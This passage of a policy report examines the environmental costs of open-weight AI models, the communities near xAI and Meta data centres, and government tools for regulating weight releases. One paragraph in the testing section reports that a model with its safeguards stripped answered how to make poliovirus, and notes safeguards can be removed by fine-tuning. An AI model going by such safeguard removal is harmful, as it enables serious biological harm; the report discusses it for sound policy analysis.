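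The final training runs used only a small part of the computing time for Olmo 3, while failed runs, trials of different data and other experiments used 82 percent. Experiments used 68.5 percent in the first and largest stage of training, so someone who reuses the result of that stage may save about three times the energy of its final run. But that person still has to run their own experiments, and experiments took more than 91 percent of the computing time in Olmo 3's later stages. Morrison and colleagues (2026) contrast the 82 percent with about 50 percent for the earlier OLMo models. The share for those models was only about a third according to the earlier paper's own energy figures (459 MWh for experiments and 913 MWh for final runs), so the increase was steeper than Morrison and colleagues suggest.

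### Shared and scattered hosting

A company that serves thousands of customers from the same chips can keep its batches of requests full, but a university department with its own server usually can't. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates that a request to a shared cloud service takes about 1.6 Wh, while the same request to a large open-weight model on a Mac Studio, a powerful desktop computer, takes 5.9 to 10.3 Wh.

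The paper estimates that the Mac uses less energy per request than a data-centre server that one organisation keeps for itself. Assuming that the hardware is busy 30 percent of the time, it gives 19 Wh for the Mac and 37 Wh for a server with two H100 chips. This calculation contains mistakes. The paper's own assumptions about power and speed give about 16 Wh for the server, and about 8 Wh for the Mac if its lower idle power is also counted. The Mac still uses about half as much as the server, but about five times as much as the shared service. All of these are estimates based on published power figures, not metered use, with a stated uncertainty of 50 percent for the cloud service and the server.

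Models run most efficiently on shared hardware, and open-weight models can be run this way too. Customers who use DeepSeek or Kimi through a marketplace such as OpenRouter share commercial hosts with many others. Waste arises when organisations run private copies that they seldom use. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), which examines Dutch institutions that host their own models, finds that separate hardware in each department or organisation can lower utilisation and waste energy, and that institutions do not yet measure their consumption consistently. *WattGPU* (2026) likewise describes small deployments as often less optimised and their energy use as still poorly characterised.

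Large fleets also waste energy. *The Model Parking Tax* cites a study of 756 chips over 31 days, in which chips that had a job running but were doing no work accounted for 10.7 percent of the energy used. Google reports that idle machines account for about 10 percent of the energy used to run its Gemini assistant. Comparable figures for small private hosts would show how much energy is wasted by spreading the work among them, but nobody appears to have collected such figures on any scale.

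### Smaller models and longer answers

The strongest argument that publishing weights lowers the energy used per request is that people can choose a small model for a simple task. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) states that the impact of producing a given number of tokens is roughly proportional to the model's size.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than twenty models small enough to run on local machines on about a million real chat and reasoning queries. Between them, the small models could handle 88.7 percent of the queries, while the best single model averaged 71.4 percent. Sending each query to a local model where possible and to a large cloud model otherwise cut energy use by 60 to 80 percent compared with sending everything to the cloud. A system that picked the right model 80 percent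 of the time would still achieve about four-fifths of this saving.

Most of the saving came from using smaller models rather than from running them locally. The same model delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt on a data-centre chip as on a local chip. The developer of a closed-weight model can also send easy requests to a smaller model on its own servers. Publishing weights adds the most to the saving where customers use a small model adapted to one job instead of renting a large general one.

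Some open-weight models lose part of this advantage because they generate far more tokens per task. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and settings on 200 problems in mathematics, science and programming. DeepSeek V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 had similar accuracy, at 82.5 and 82 percent, but DeepSeek V4-Flash averaged 83,585 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 averaged 3,177. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) found a smaller gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B wrote about ten times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol when it reasoned before answering, and about the same amount when it did not.

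| Source | Open-weight model | Closed-weight model | Tokens written by the open model for each token from the closed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | DeepSeek V4-Flash, maximum effort | GPT-5.4, medium effort | 26.3 |
| Du and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9 |
| *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* | Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning | GPT-6.1 Sol | About 10 |
| *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* | Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning | GPT-6.1 Sol | About 1 |
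| *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* | GLM-5.3-flash | Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 |

Du and colleagues chose problems on which models' outputs differ greatly in length, which enlarges the gaps. The largest gap also compares DeepSeek at maximum effort with GPT-5.4 at a medium setting. Closed-weight models vary widely too. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly four times as much as Opus 4.7 for almost the same accuracy. Training, rather than the publication of weights, leads models to write at length.

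Token counts are also an unreliable measure of energy use, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. But a small model saves energy only if it can do the task without a very long answer. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the largest version uses 17 billion parameters for each token and a small version uses 9 billion, but the small version's answers are 4.4 times as long. Multiplying parameters by tokens suggests that the largest version does less than half the computation, and it gets 67.5 percent of the answers right, compared with 21.5 percent for the small version.

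### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is also called Jevons' paradox, after the economist who noticed in 1865 that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound can occur only if efficiency improves and demand responds to the change. If the energy per request halves, total energy use rises only when the number of requests more than doubles.

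Publishing weights can increase total electricity use if competition between hosts lowers prices without reducing the electricity each request takes. Every additional request that the lower prices attract then adds to the total.

*Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a finding by Meta that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. This is evidence of a rebound effect in AI generally, but it comes from inside one company and does not show what effect publishing weights has. A review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), finds that environmental research on AI's system-wide effects is limited and mostly conceptual.

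The fast growth of open-weight models on Vercel and OpenRouter doesn't settle the question either, because their share of tokens rises when customers switch from closed-weight models, even if they send no more requests. To measure the rebound from publication, researchers would need to know how the total number of requests changed after a release lowered prices, including requests to private copies, which nobody counts.

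### What developers disclose, and what outsiders can measure

Several developers of open-weight models have published figures for energy, emissions or water. They draw the boundaries very differently.

| Model | What the figures cover | Electricity | Emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Water (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Final training | 157 MWh | 52 | 202 |
| Olmo 3 family | Final training, experiments, generated data and hardware | 12.3 GWh | 4,251 | 15,887 |
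| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Main training runs | About 5.2 GWh | 1,999 | Not given |
| Mistral Large 2 | Training, 18 months of use and hardware | Not given | 20,400 | 281,000 |

Mistral's emissions figure in the table is about ten times Meta's, but it also covers 18 months of use and the manufacture of servers, so it does not show that Mistral's model is ten times as harmful. Meta's 1,999 tonnes reflect the power grids where the training took place. Meta also reports a second figure of zero, because it buys enough renewable electricity to match its consumption. Mistral worked on its study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. According to TechSpot, training and use together produced 85.5 percent of the emissions and 91 percent of the water consumption in Mistral's study.

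Developers of closed-weight models publish less about training, and Morrison and colleagues (2025) note that they do not typically document energy use at all. Google has published the most thorough disclosure for inference. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water and caused 0.03 grams of emissions. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, other server components 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data-centre overhead about 0.02 Wh each. Google had cut the energy per prompt 33-fold in a year. The figures exclude training. They also don't show how much the heaviest requests use, because Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. OpenAI's chief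 executive, Sam Altman, has given a similar figure of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT without explaining what it includes.

Mistral's figures for a 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, are far higher: 1.14 grams of emissions and 45 millilitres of water. Accounting explains part of the gap. Google subtracts the clean electricity it buys, and without that subtraction its emissions figure would be about 0.09 grams. Google also counts only the water that cools its data centres. Adding water for power generation at the rate that applied to Olmo 3 would bring its water figure to about 0.57 millilitres. A large gap would remain, and neither company publishes enough to show how much of it comes from manufacturing, model size, response length or hardware efficiency. Publishing the weights does not directly contribute to the gap, because Mistral runs Le Chat on its own service, as the developer of a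 closed-weight model would.

Outsiders cannot check Google's figures. With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and measure the power it draws, but the weights don't show how much energy training used. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues measured Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and found that it took half as much energy per request as OLMo 2 7B in full batches. They could not work out how many requests would use as much energy as training Qwen had, because Alibaba had not published the training figure.

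Outsiders have to estimate the energy use of closed-weight models from indirect evidence such as response time. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) tests this approach by running Mistral models on local machines and through an API. The API was faster than every local set-up, but a fast response can come from more efficient hardware or from more hardware, so response time alone is not enough to determine energy use.

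Energy measurements of open-weight models depend on the test method. Elsworth and colleagues point out that two methods gave figures of about 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a six-fold difference. Some benchmarks process one request at a time, which almost no commercial host would do. To compare models fairly, a government would therefore need test conditions that resemble real use, as well as the data on training that only developers hold. Legal duties to report energy use could supply some of that data.

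### Water and materials

Data centres use water directly if they cool their machines by evaporation, and power stations use it to generate the electricity. Olmo 3 was trained in a data centre with closed-loop cooling that evaporates no water, so all of the model's operational water use came from power generation, at 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. The same training can use much more water elsewhere. The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 7B in Texas and the 13B version in Iowa. The 13B model took about one and a half times as much electricity as the 7B model and more than four times as much water.

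Publishing weights can therefore change water use by changing where people run a model, even if electricity use stays the same. A laptop running a small model uses no cooling water, though the power station supplying it may use some. Morrison and colleagues (2026) conclude that rules to save water should address cooling systems and power generation rather than the AI workload itself.

There is much less information about materials. Mistral measures the depletion of metals and minerals in equivalent kilograms of antimony, a scarce element. Its total for Mistral Large 2 is 660 kilograms, which at its stated conversion rate equals the depletion from mining about 280 kilograms of gold. A single response accounts for 0.16 milligrams. Carbone 4 says that manufacturing chips and data centres makes up a significant share of the total footprint but is hard to measure because data is lacking. The Allen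 Institute had to use another source's estimate of 463 kilograms of emissions per chip because Nvidia had not published one.

The effect of publication on materials depends on whether people buy hardware to run the models. Running a small model on a computer its owner already has adds almost nothing. If a company buys a server for its own copy and uses it 30 percent of the time, each hour of useful work carries more than three times the manufacturing burden of an hour on a server that is always busy. Where the electricity is clean, manufacturing could be the largest environmental burden of hosting models on many separate servers, but none of these studies measured it.

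### What governments have concluded

In *Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates questions for Congress, found that generative AI uses significant energy and water but that companies generally do not report the details. It described the environmental effects as unknown or unclear. The headline findings cover generative AI as a whole and do not separate open-weight from closed-weight models.

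In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that data centres' energy demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency's April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, had put their electricity use in 2030 at about 945 terawatt-hours.

On that scale, the training energy saved by reusing models looks small. If publication had spared a hundred developers the energy used to create Olmo 3, including all the experiments, the one-time saving would have been about 1.2 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.1% of one year's projected use. The largest models take far more energy to train, so the real saving could be greater. Still, the number of requests and the energy each one takes will probably affect total use more than avoided training.

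The IEA's total does not show how much of the growth comes from open-weight models. It also covers only data centres, so moving a request from a data centre to a desktop computer would lower the total even if the desktop used several times as much electricity.

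## Which communities bear the costs, and which gain?

People who live near a data centre face the same noise, air pollution and pressure on power bills whether or not the developer publishes the model it trained there. Publishing the model can change where people run it and who can use it. The burdens of training therefore stay in a few places, while most of those who benefit from open weights live elsewhere.

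Publishing a model's weights can change where inference runs, as with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve K3 from their own data centres, near other communities. This probably added inference in those places without reducing it at Moonshot's sites, since Moonshot already had more customers than it could serve. If a developer has spare capacity, however, users who move to another host lower the demand at its site, at least until it finds other work for the chips.

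### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has published the weights of two generations of its Grok model. It trained neither at the Memphis data centres that have made it controversial. Grok 1 came out in March 2024, the month xAI arrived in the city. For Grok 2, xAI leased 24,000 chips from Oracle, according to The Decoder. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* adds that the licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects but forbids using the model to train other large models.

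Grok 3 was the first version that xAI planned to train in Memphis (Fortune, 2024). Musk promised in August 2025 to publish its weights in about six months and repeated the pledge in February 2026 (TechBriefly, 2026). xAI does not appear to have done so, so people in the area have thus far lived near the training of closed-weight models. Publishing the weights now would not undo the pollution from training Grok 3.

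xAI's second large data centre, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the gas turbines that power it are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The company has since added a third data centre in Southaven. It expects the expansion to bring its computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts, according to the Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026).

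| Date | Event at the Southaven power plant |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | The state regulator tells xAI that turbines on trailers need no air permit if each stays for twelve months or less |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | 27 temporary turbines arrive |
| 17 February 2026 | Residents speak at a public hearing in Southaven |
| 10 March 2026 | The state permit board approves 41 permanent turbines |
| 24 March to 15 July 2026 | 42 more temporary turbines arrive |
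| 30 July 2026 | The regulator and xAI agree on dates for retiring all 69 |
| 30 October 2026 | A federal judge rules that the turbines are not exempt from permits |

The turbine counts and arrival dates come from the inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*. The 69 temporary turbines had a total rated capacity of about 1,776 megawatts. Fourteen have selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The order describes those 14 as able to meet the limits for the permanent turbines, but makes no such finding for the other 55. The last temporary turbine can stay until July 2027.

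The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's claim that xAI's Mississippi plant, which then had at least 27 turbines, could release roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a later figure of over 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Both are allegations based on what the turbines could emit, not measurements of the air people breathe. The two figures need not conflict, because the number of turbines more than doubled in between.

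In February, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) described the turbines as running in a Black community. Noise is also a frequent complaint. One man told the permit board that he no longer wanted to live in his home of twenty years and that some neighbours had already moved (Our Tupelo, 2026).

xAI's defence in court is that it relied on the regulator's view. On its website, xAI's *Fact V. Fiction* concentrates on Memphis. It states that all the temporary turbines at the first site, a former Electrolux factory, have gone, and that 12 permitted ones will eventually serve only as backup. It also states that xAI has no plans for turbines at its next data centre in Memphis. That can be true while dozens of turbines run a short distance away in Mississippi.

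Electricity bills have caused less dispute here, partly because xAI generates so much of its own power. The company reports spending $35 million on one substation, committing $20 million to another and paying for upgrades to the transmission system. It has also agreed to disconnect from the grid when supplies are short. These measures protect other customers from some costs, but using turbines beside the data centre instead of grid power adds to air pollution.

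The facts about water are less clear. *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*, published by the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, states that xAI takes no water from the city's aquifer for industrial use. Urban Renewal Atlas' *xAI, African-American* reports that the site used about one million gallons a day in mid-2025 from the municipal supply, which comes entirely from that aquifer, but notes that the figure was disputed. xAI is building an $80 million wastewater recycling plant and expects it to save 4.745 billion gallons a year, which assumes that the plant runs at its full capacity of 13 million gallons every day. If it does, it could supply other factories as well as xAI and leave more water in the aquifer than if xAI had never come.

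The chamber expects up to 500 jobs. It reports that xAI has paid tens of millions of dollars in local taxes and expects the total to pass $100 million by next year. Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site* quotes a post in which xAI said it employs almost 3,000 people locally. That figure includes construction workers, whose jobs usually end when construction is finished.

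Mississippi expects xAI's $20 billion Southaven project to create hundreds of permanent jobs. Even 1,000 jobs would work out to $20 million of investment per job. The state has exempted the data centre's computing equipment and software from sales tax, and the city and county have agreed to negotiated fees in place of ordinary property tax. At Mississippi's general sales tax rate of 7 percent, the state forgoes $70 million on each $1 billion of exempt equipment. The state has lost nothing by granting the exemption if xAI would otherwise have built elsewhere, but outsiders cannot check whether it would have.

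### Meta in Louisiana

Meta is building its largest data centre, Hyperion, in Richland Parish, in rural northern Louisiana. The planned investment has grown from $10 billion to $50 billion and the planned power to 5 gigawatts (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). Meta announced the project in December 2024, four months before it published Llama 4, so it cannot have trained that model or any earlier Llama there. It is unclear whether the site had any part in Muse Glimmer, the small model that Meta published in August 2026.

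Here the electricity comes from the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, so the main dispute is about bills. IEEFA, a think tank that favours a move away from fossil fuels, reports in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that Entergy plans ten new gas plants for the project. IEEFA expects the data centre to draw about four times as much power as New Orleans does at its peak. *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that seven of the plants are for the expansion, which also needs batteries and hundreds of miles of transmission lines.

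A utility normally recovers the cost of a power plant from its customers over several decades. If Meta pays its share throughout that time, other customers may even benefit, because a large buyer helps cover the grid's fixed costs. If Meta uses less power than planned or leaves early, other customers have to pay for plants they did not need. Higher construction costs increase that risk. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants is already over its original budget.

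*Entergy proposal to build additional gas plants in Richland Parish* (Gallinaro, 2026) reports that three groups have joined to challenge the seven additional plants. *Meta hides data center info* (Arbaje, 2026) argues that Meta is withholding information about the project while passing more of the risk to Entergy's customers. Nobody can estimate the risk to other customers without knowing how much power Meta has promised to buy and for how long. Entergy replies that the investment will benefit its customers and bring jobs (Gallinaro, 2026, *Entergy*).

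In December 2026 Meta agreed to pay $331 million of additional power costs. Mckendry (2026) reports in *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal* that $238 million would go towards Entergy's Westlake plant and that the settlement would reduce the burden on other customers. The settlement was still a proposal before the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator. The payment is better compared with the cost of the ten plants and the length of Meta's contract than with Meta's planned investment, of which it is less than 1 percent.

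Meta expects the site to bring in large local tax revenues. But Louisiana created a sales-tax rebate for data-centre equipment in 2024, so the parish and the state may collect less tax on the chips than on the building.

### What residents can influence

Each public body that rules on a data centre reviews only part of the project. A planning board considers land use, an environmental regulator considers emissions, and a utility commission considers power plants and prices. Residents who object to the whole project have to tailor their objection to each body. They may also hear about the project late. In Memphis, city councilwoman Yolanda Cooper-Sutton first learned of xAI's plans from the evening news, according to *Musk Mucking Up Memphis*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal.

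Southaven residents had a hearing in February on the air permit for xAI's turbines. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that hundreds attended. About 30 spoke against the turbines, according to Rozier (2026), and Mississippi Free Press describes the opposition as unanimous. Three weeks later, the permit board unanimously approved the turbines. It met in Jackson, nearly three hours away, on an election day, and the regulator had announced the meeting by email only five days before, as the NAACP (2026) complained.

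Other evidence suggests that the state had set its timetable before the public could comment. In December 2025 an official wrote to the federal Environmental Protection Agency that upper management wanted the draft permit out for public notice by 15 January. Officials may hurry a permit for good reasons, and this one replaced an arrangement in which the turbines had no permit. The board must approve an application that meets the legal standards, however many people oppose it. But a hearing that can change only a permit's terms gives residents much less influence than they may expect.

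The permit also left the plant's total generating capacity unsettled. Mississippi Free Press reported in March that the 41 permanent turbines would replace the 27 temporary ones. Within four months, 42 more temporary turbines had arrived under the mobile exemption, without the permit process that residents had just taken part in.

The NAACP's lawsuit has so far achieved more than the hearings. Judge Debra M. Brown accepted that Mississippi's regulator had told xAI it needed no permit, but held that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. The case can now proceed, and xAI could face penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Few communities can rely on such suits, because they take lawyers and years of work. Earthjustice describes them as often "a last resort" in *Judge throws out U.S.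 DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). It represents the Southaven plaintiffs with the Southern Environmental Law Center.

### What changed in 2026

The ruling in Southaven could limit developers' use of trailer-mounted generators to start up quickly. Because it came from a trial court, other courts do not have to follow it, but a company planning the same arrangement now risks large penalties. Mississippi had already stopped xAI from bringing in more temporary turbines after 15 July.

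The Louisiana settlement takes an approach to electricity bills that other states had begun to turn into general rules. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had asked for, even if they used less. A 2025 Texas law requires very large new users to contribute to the cost of connecting them and allows the grid operator to cut them off in an emergency. General rules have an advantage over a negotiated payment like Meta's because they apply to every large customer, and residents do not have to fight each case separately.

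Some communities have temporarily stopped approving new data centres while officials rewrite the rules. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. A moratorium gives residents time, but a developer can build in the next county instead, and people near the new site may have less money or political influence to oppose it.

All these rules apply to electricity, buildings or emissions, and none depends on whether a model is open. Mississippi's order on the turbines lists each machine's type, capacity, emission controls and retirement date but does not mention model weights. The governor's announcement describes Grok as a product without saying whether anyone may download it. An air regulator can reasonably ignore openness, since a turbine emits the same nitrogen oxides either way. A developer therefore cannot fairly present its open models as a benefit to the neighbours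 unless the site trains those models and the neighbours use them.

### Who gains from published weights

The main official claim about which communities gain comes from NTIA's report. NTIA wrote that open models may give AI access to communities that large companies would not serve because those communities are too small to be profitable or have needs that are too specialised. It thought this could also lead to products and services designed for them.

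Small languages are the most obvious test of whether communities benefit. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The example shows that a group can make useful AI for itself where companies have little reason to. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because the broadcaster's most valuable contribution is its own recordings. Its licence keeps those with the communities that provided them and deliberately restricts what others may do with them. Some communities want control over how people use their language more than they want openness.

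Apertus, the Swiss public model, comes closer to what NTIA had in mind. Its developers trained the first version on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. Because the model is fully open, a school or local company can adapt it without asking permission. But training on a language does not guarantee good answers in it. To find out whether Romansh speakers gain, researchers would have to compare Apertus with the closed-weight models those speakers can already use, which may also handle Romansh reasonably well.

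Mozilla also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf with a phone and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. A hosted model could not serve these farmers while they are offline. A company could supply such a model in an app without publishing its weights, but publishing them would allow a local organisation to adapt the model to another crop or disease, even if the original developer had lost interest.

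Hospitals and schools gain from open-weight models mainly because they can keep sensitive data on their own machines, which NTIA considered especially relevant to health care and education. But many hospitals can already buy closed-weight models under contracts that protect patient data. These hospitals benefit only to the extent that running their own copy is cheaper, more private or more reliable, which will vary by hospital.

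Universities and charities gain because they can study and adapt models they could not afford to train. But NTIA cautioned that researchers still need computing power and often the training data, and that developers of open models usually lack the user feedback records that help closed-weight developers improve. Some universities have the staff and equipment to host their own models, as the Dutch institutions do, but smaller colleges are likely to find this harder.

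People assessed by AI systems may gain from open weights even if they never use a model. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024) describes an algorithm that scored families for child-welfare investigation in a Pennsylvania county. The algorithm relied on government records, which over-represent people who have more contact with public agencies. Outsiders needed the weights, training data and design information to assess it, so published weights alone would give a family or its lawyer only part of what they need. Many systems that make such decisions are also much simpler than foundation models.

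### Hardware, skill and money

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but groups that large companies neglect often lack the means to run one as large as Kimi K3. A community organisation can rent K3 from a host instead. It then depends on a company's prices and an internet connection, much as it would with a closed-weight model, but it can still change hosts.

Small models remove most of the hardware barrier, but skill is harder to find. Someone has to collect examples, fine-tune the model, check its answers and fix it when it fails. A large company can spread the cost of this work over millions of customers, whereas a language with 10,000 speakers may have two or three people able to do it. NTIA acknowledged that the benefits of open weights depend on computing power, staff and funding. It also cited an argument that open-source software has increased global inequality, because people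 who already have skills and equipment can do the most with free software.

NTIA's claim therefore holds in some cases but not as a general rule. Open weights help a neglected group most when a small model is enough, the group has its own data, and someone funds the work for several years. The Swiss and New Zealand examples both had an institution's support. Where no such institution exists, a government that wants neglected groups to benefit would probably achieve more by paying for staff, data and shared computing than by only encouraging developers to publish weights.

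### Who decides

National governments usually set the policy on releasing weights, and developers decide within that policy whether to release them. Local and regional bodies decide most questions about sites: a county health department for the turbines in Memphis, a state permit board for those in Southaven, Mississippi, and a state utility commission for the gas plants in Louisiana. The effects can cross these bodies' borders. Mississippi's board approved the turbines for a data centre in Tennessee, and air pollution from Southaven can drift into Memphis, whose residents do not elect Mississippi's officials.

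The Justice Department has also tried to end the NAACP's Southaven suit, but the judge refused on 19 October. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit. If the department succeeds, residents will lose the route that has helped them most so far, and a decision about local air will depend more on national AI policy.

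A state could grant a tax exemption only to developers that publish some of the models they train at the site. Taxpayers would then get access to those models in return for the lost revenue. But people who live beside the site's turbines would benefit no more than anyone else who can download the models, so the state would still need to address local air quality, noise and utility bills directly.

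## What can a government do before and after weights are published?

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a government that wants to influence the release only has to deal with that developer. Afterwards, it has to work through hosting sites, cloud companies, its own agencies and individual users, many of them abroad. The table lists the main tools in the order a government could use them.

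| Tool | Who has to comply | Cost to legitimate users | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developer | Later releases | Users can alter the model after the test |
| Licensing | Developer | Delay, and some models never appear | Developers abroad need no licence |
| Staged release | Developer | Outsiders have to wait or apply | One leaked copy ends it |
| Liability | Developer, or whoever modifies the model | Fewer releases, especially by small developers | Courts may not be able to trace a copy or reach a foreign company |
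| Export controls | Whoever sends the weights abroad | Identity checks | Public copies cross borders freely |
| Duties on hosting sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | Slower uploads and mistaken removals | Foreign sites and file-sharing |
| Procurement bans | Public agencies and their suppliers | Less choice, higher prices | Private use continues |
| Limits on commercial hosting | Cloud companies | No affordable access to large models | Foreign hosts, and small models at home |
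| Laws against particular uses | Users | Little, if the law is narrow | Offenders are hard to find |

### Testing, licensing and staged release

Testing before release achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result. British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, but neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to wait. An August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory reviews should cover open-weight models and would be ineffective without a ban to back them up.

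The commentary also addresses the objection that users can strip out a model's safeguards in minutes, so criminals will not be using the version that passed the test. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. Tech Policy Press replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is a good reason to want safeguards on both kinds of model, but a test that leaves them in place still doesn't measure what a model can do without them. To measure that, testers would first have to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

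Under a licensing scheme, a developer may publish a model only after an official approves it. The scheme also needs a rule for altered versions. No office could test all 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, but if derivatives need no licence, a developer can publish a model that passes the test and leave others to add the dangerous ability. The United States tried a compromise in a January 2025 export rule, which exempted only small alterations.

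Staged release depends on every early recipient keeping the weights private. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had put the weights on BitTorrent.

### Liability

Liability gives developers a financial reason to test more thoroughly or hold a model back, without an official having to approve each release. It works best when a court can tell who caused the harm. If the offender ran a private copy, the victim may never learn which model the offender used, let alone who altered it.

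Lawmakers also have to decide when responsibility passes from the original developer to someone who modifies the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have given a developer's duties to anyone who spent more than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a very large model. Removing safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer could still have faced claims over many altered copies.

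A university or small company may be unable to insure itself against liability claims and may stop publishing weights. A foreign developer with no assets in the country can ignore the claims. Even a large company might be unable to pay for the damage after a catastrophe, so liability is a weak substitute for prevention where the possible harm is greatest.

### What export law can reach

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian technologies need an export licence. An export can be a transfer abroad or a "deemed export", which is the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving someone a model's weights is probably a release, but letting them query the model through a hosted service probably isn't, because they never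 see the weights.

The essay considers the counterargument that access to a hosted model may amount to a transfer of the technology if a foreign company can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a process called distillation. But under export law, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, points out that a bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks that power now.

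American export regulations also exempt software and technology that is already public, so they suit closed-weight models better than open-weight ones. They fit best when a company sends private weights abroad as a file. They can apply to technology outside the US through catch-all controls and the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology (Cremean, 2026).

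### The rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the first American rule to put model weights on the export-control list. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau would normally have refused licences, except for the United States' 18 closest partners on such technology, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. It did not add restrictions on using a model through an API.

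BIS exempted published weights, following NTIA's advice. It knew of no open-weight model trained with that much computation, and it judged the best open-weight models less capable than the best closed-weight ones. It also concluded that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks, citing small groups that research AI safety and small companies that build translation tools.

The exemption was for published models, and the regulations generally count material as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. WilmerHale noted in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that the exemption would depend on the terms of each model's licence. Kimi K3's licence lets anyone download the model but restricts large hosting companies, so lawyers could have disputed whether an American model with a similar licence counted as published.

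Someone who fine-tuned a published model could keep the result private and still export it without a licence if the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or, if higher, a quarter of the computation needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. For example, if matching the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 5 × 10^25.

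BIS also exempted closed-weight models less capable than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would have much reason to steal them. A Chinese open-weight release could therefore have exempted an American closed-weight model from the controls. If open-weight models catch up in two to five months, as Hugging Face estimates, the rule would have restricted each generation of closed-weight models for only about that long.

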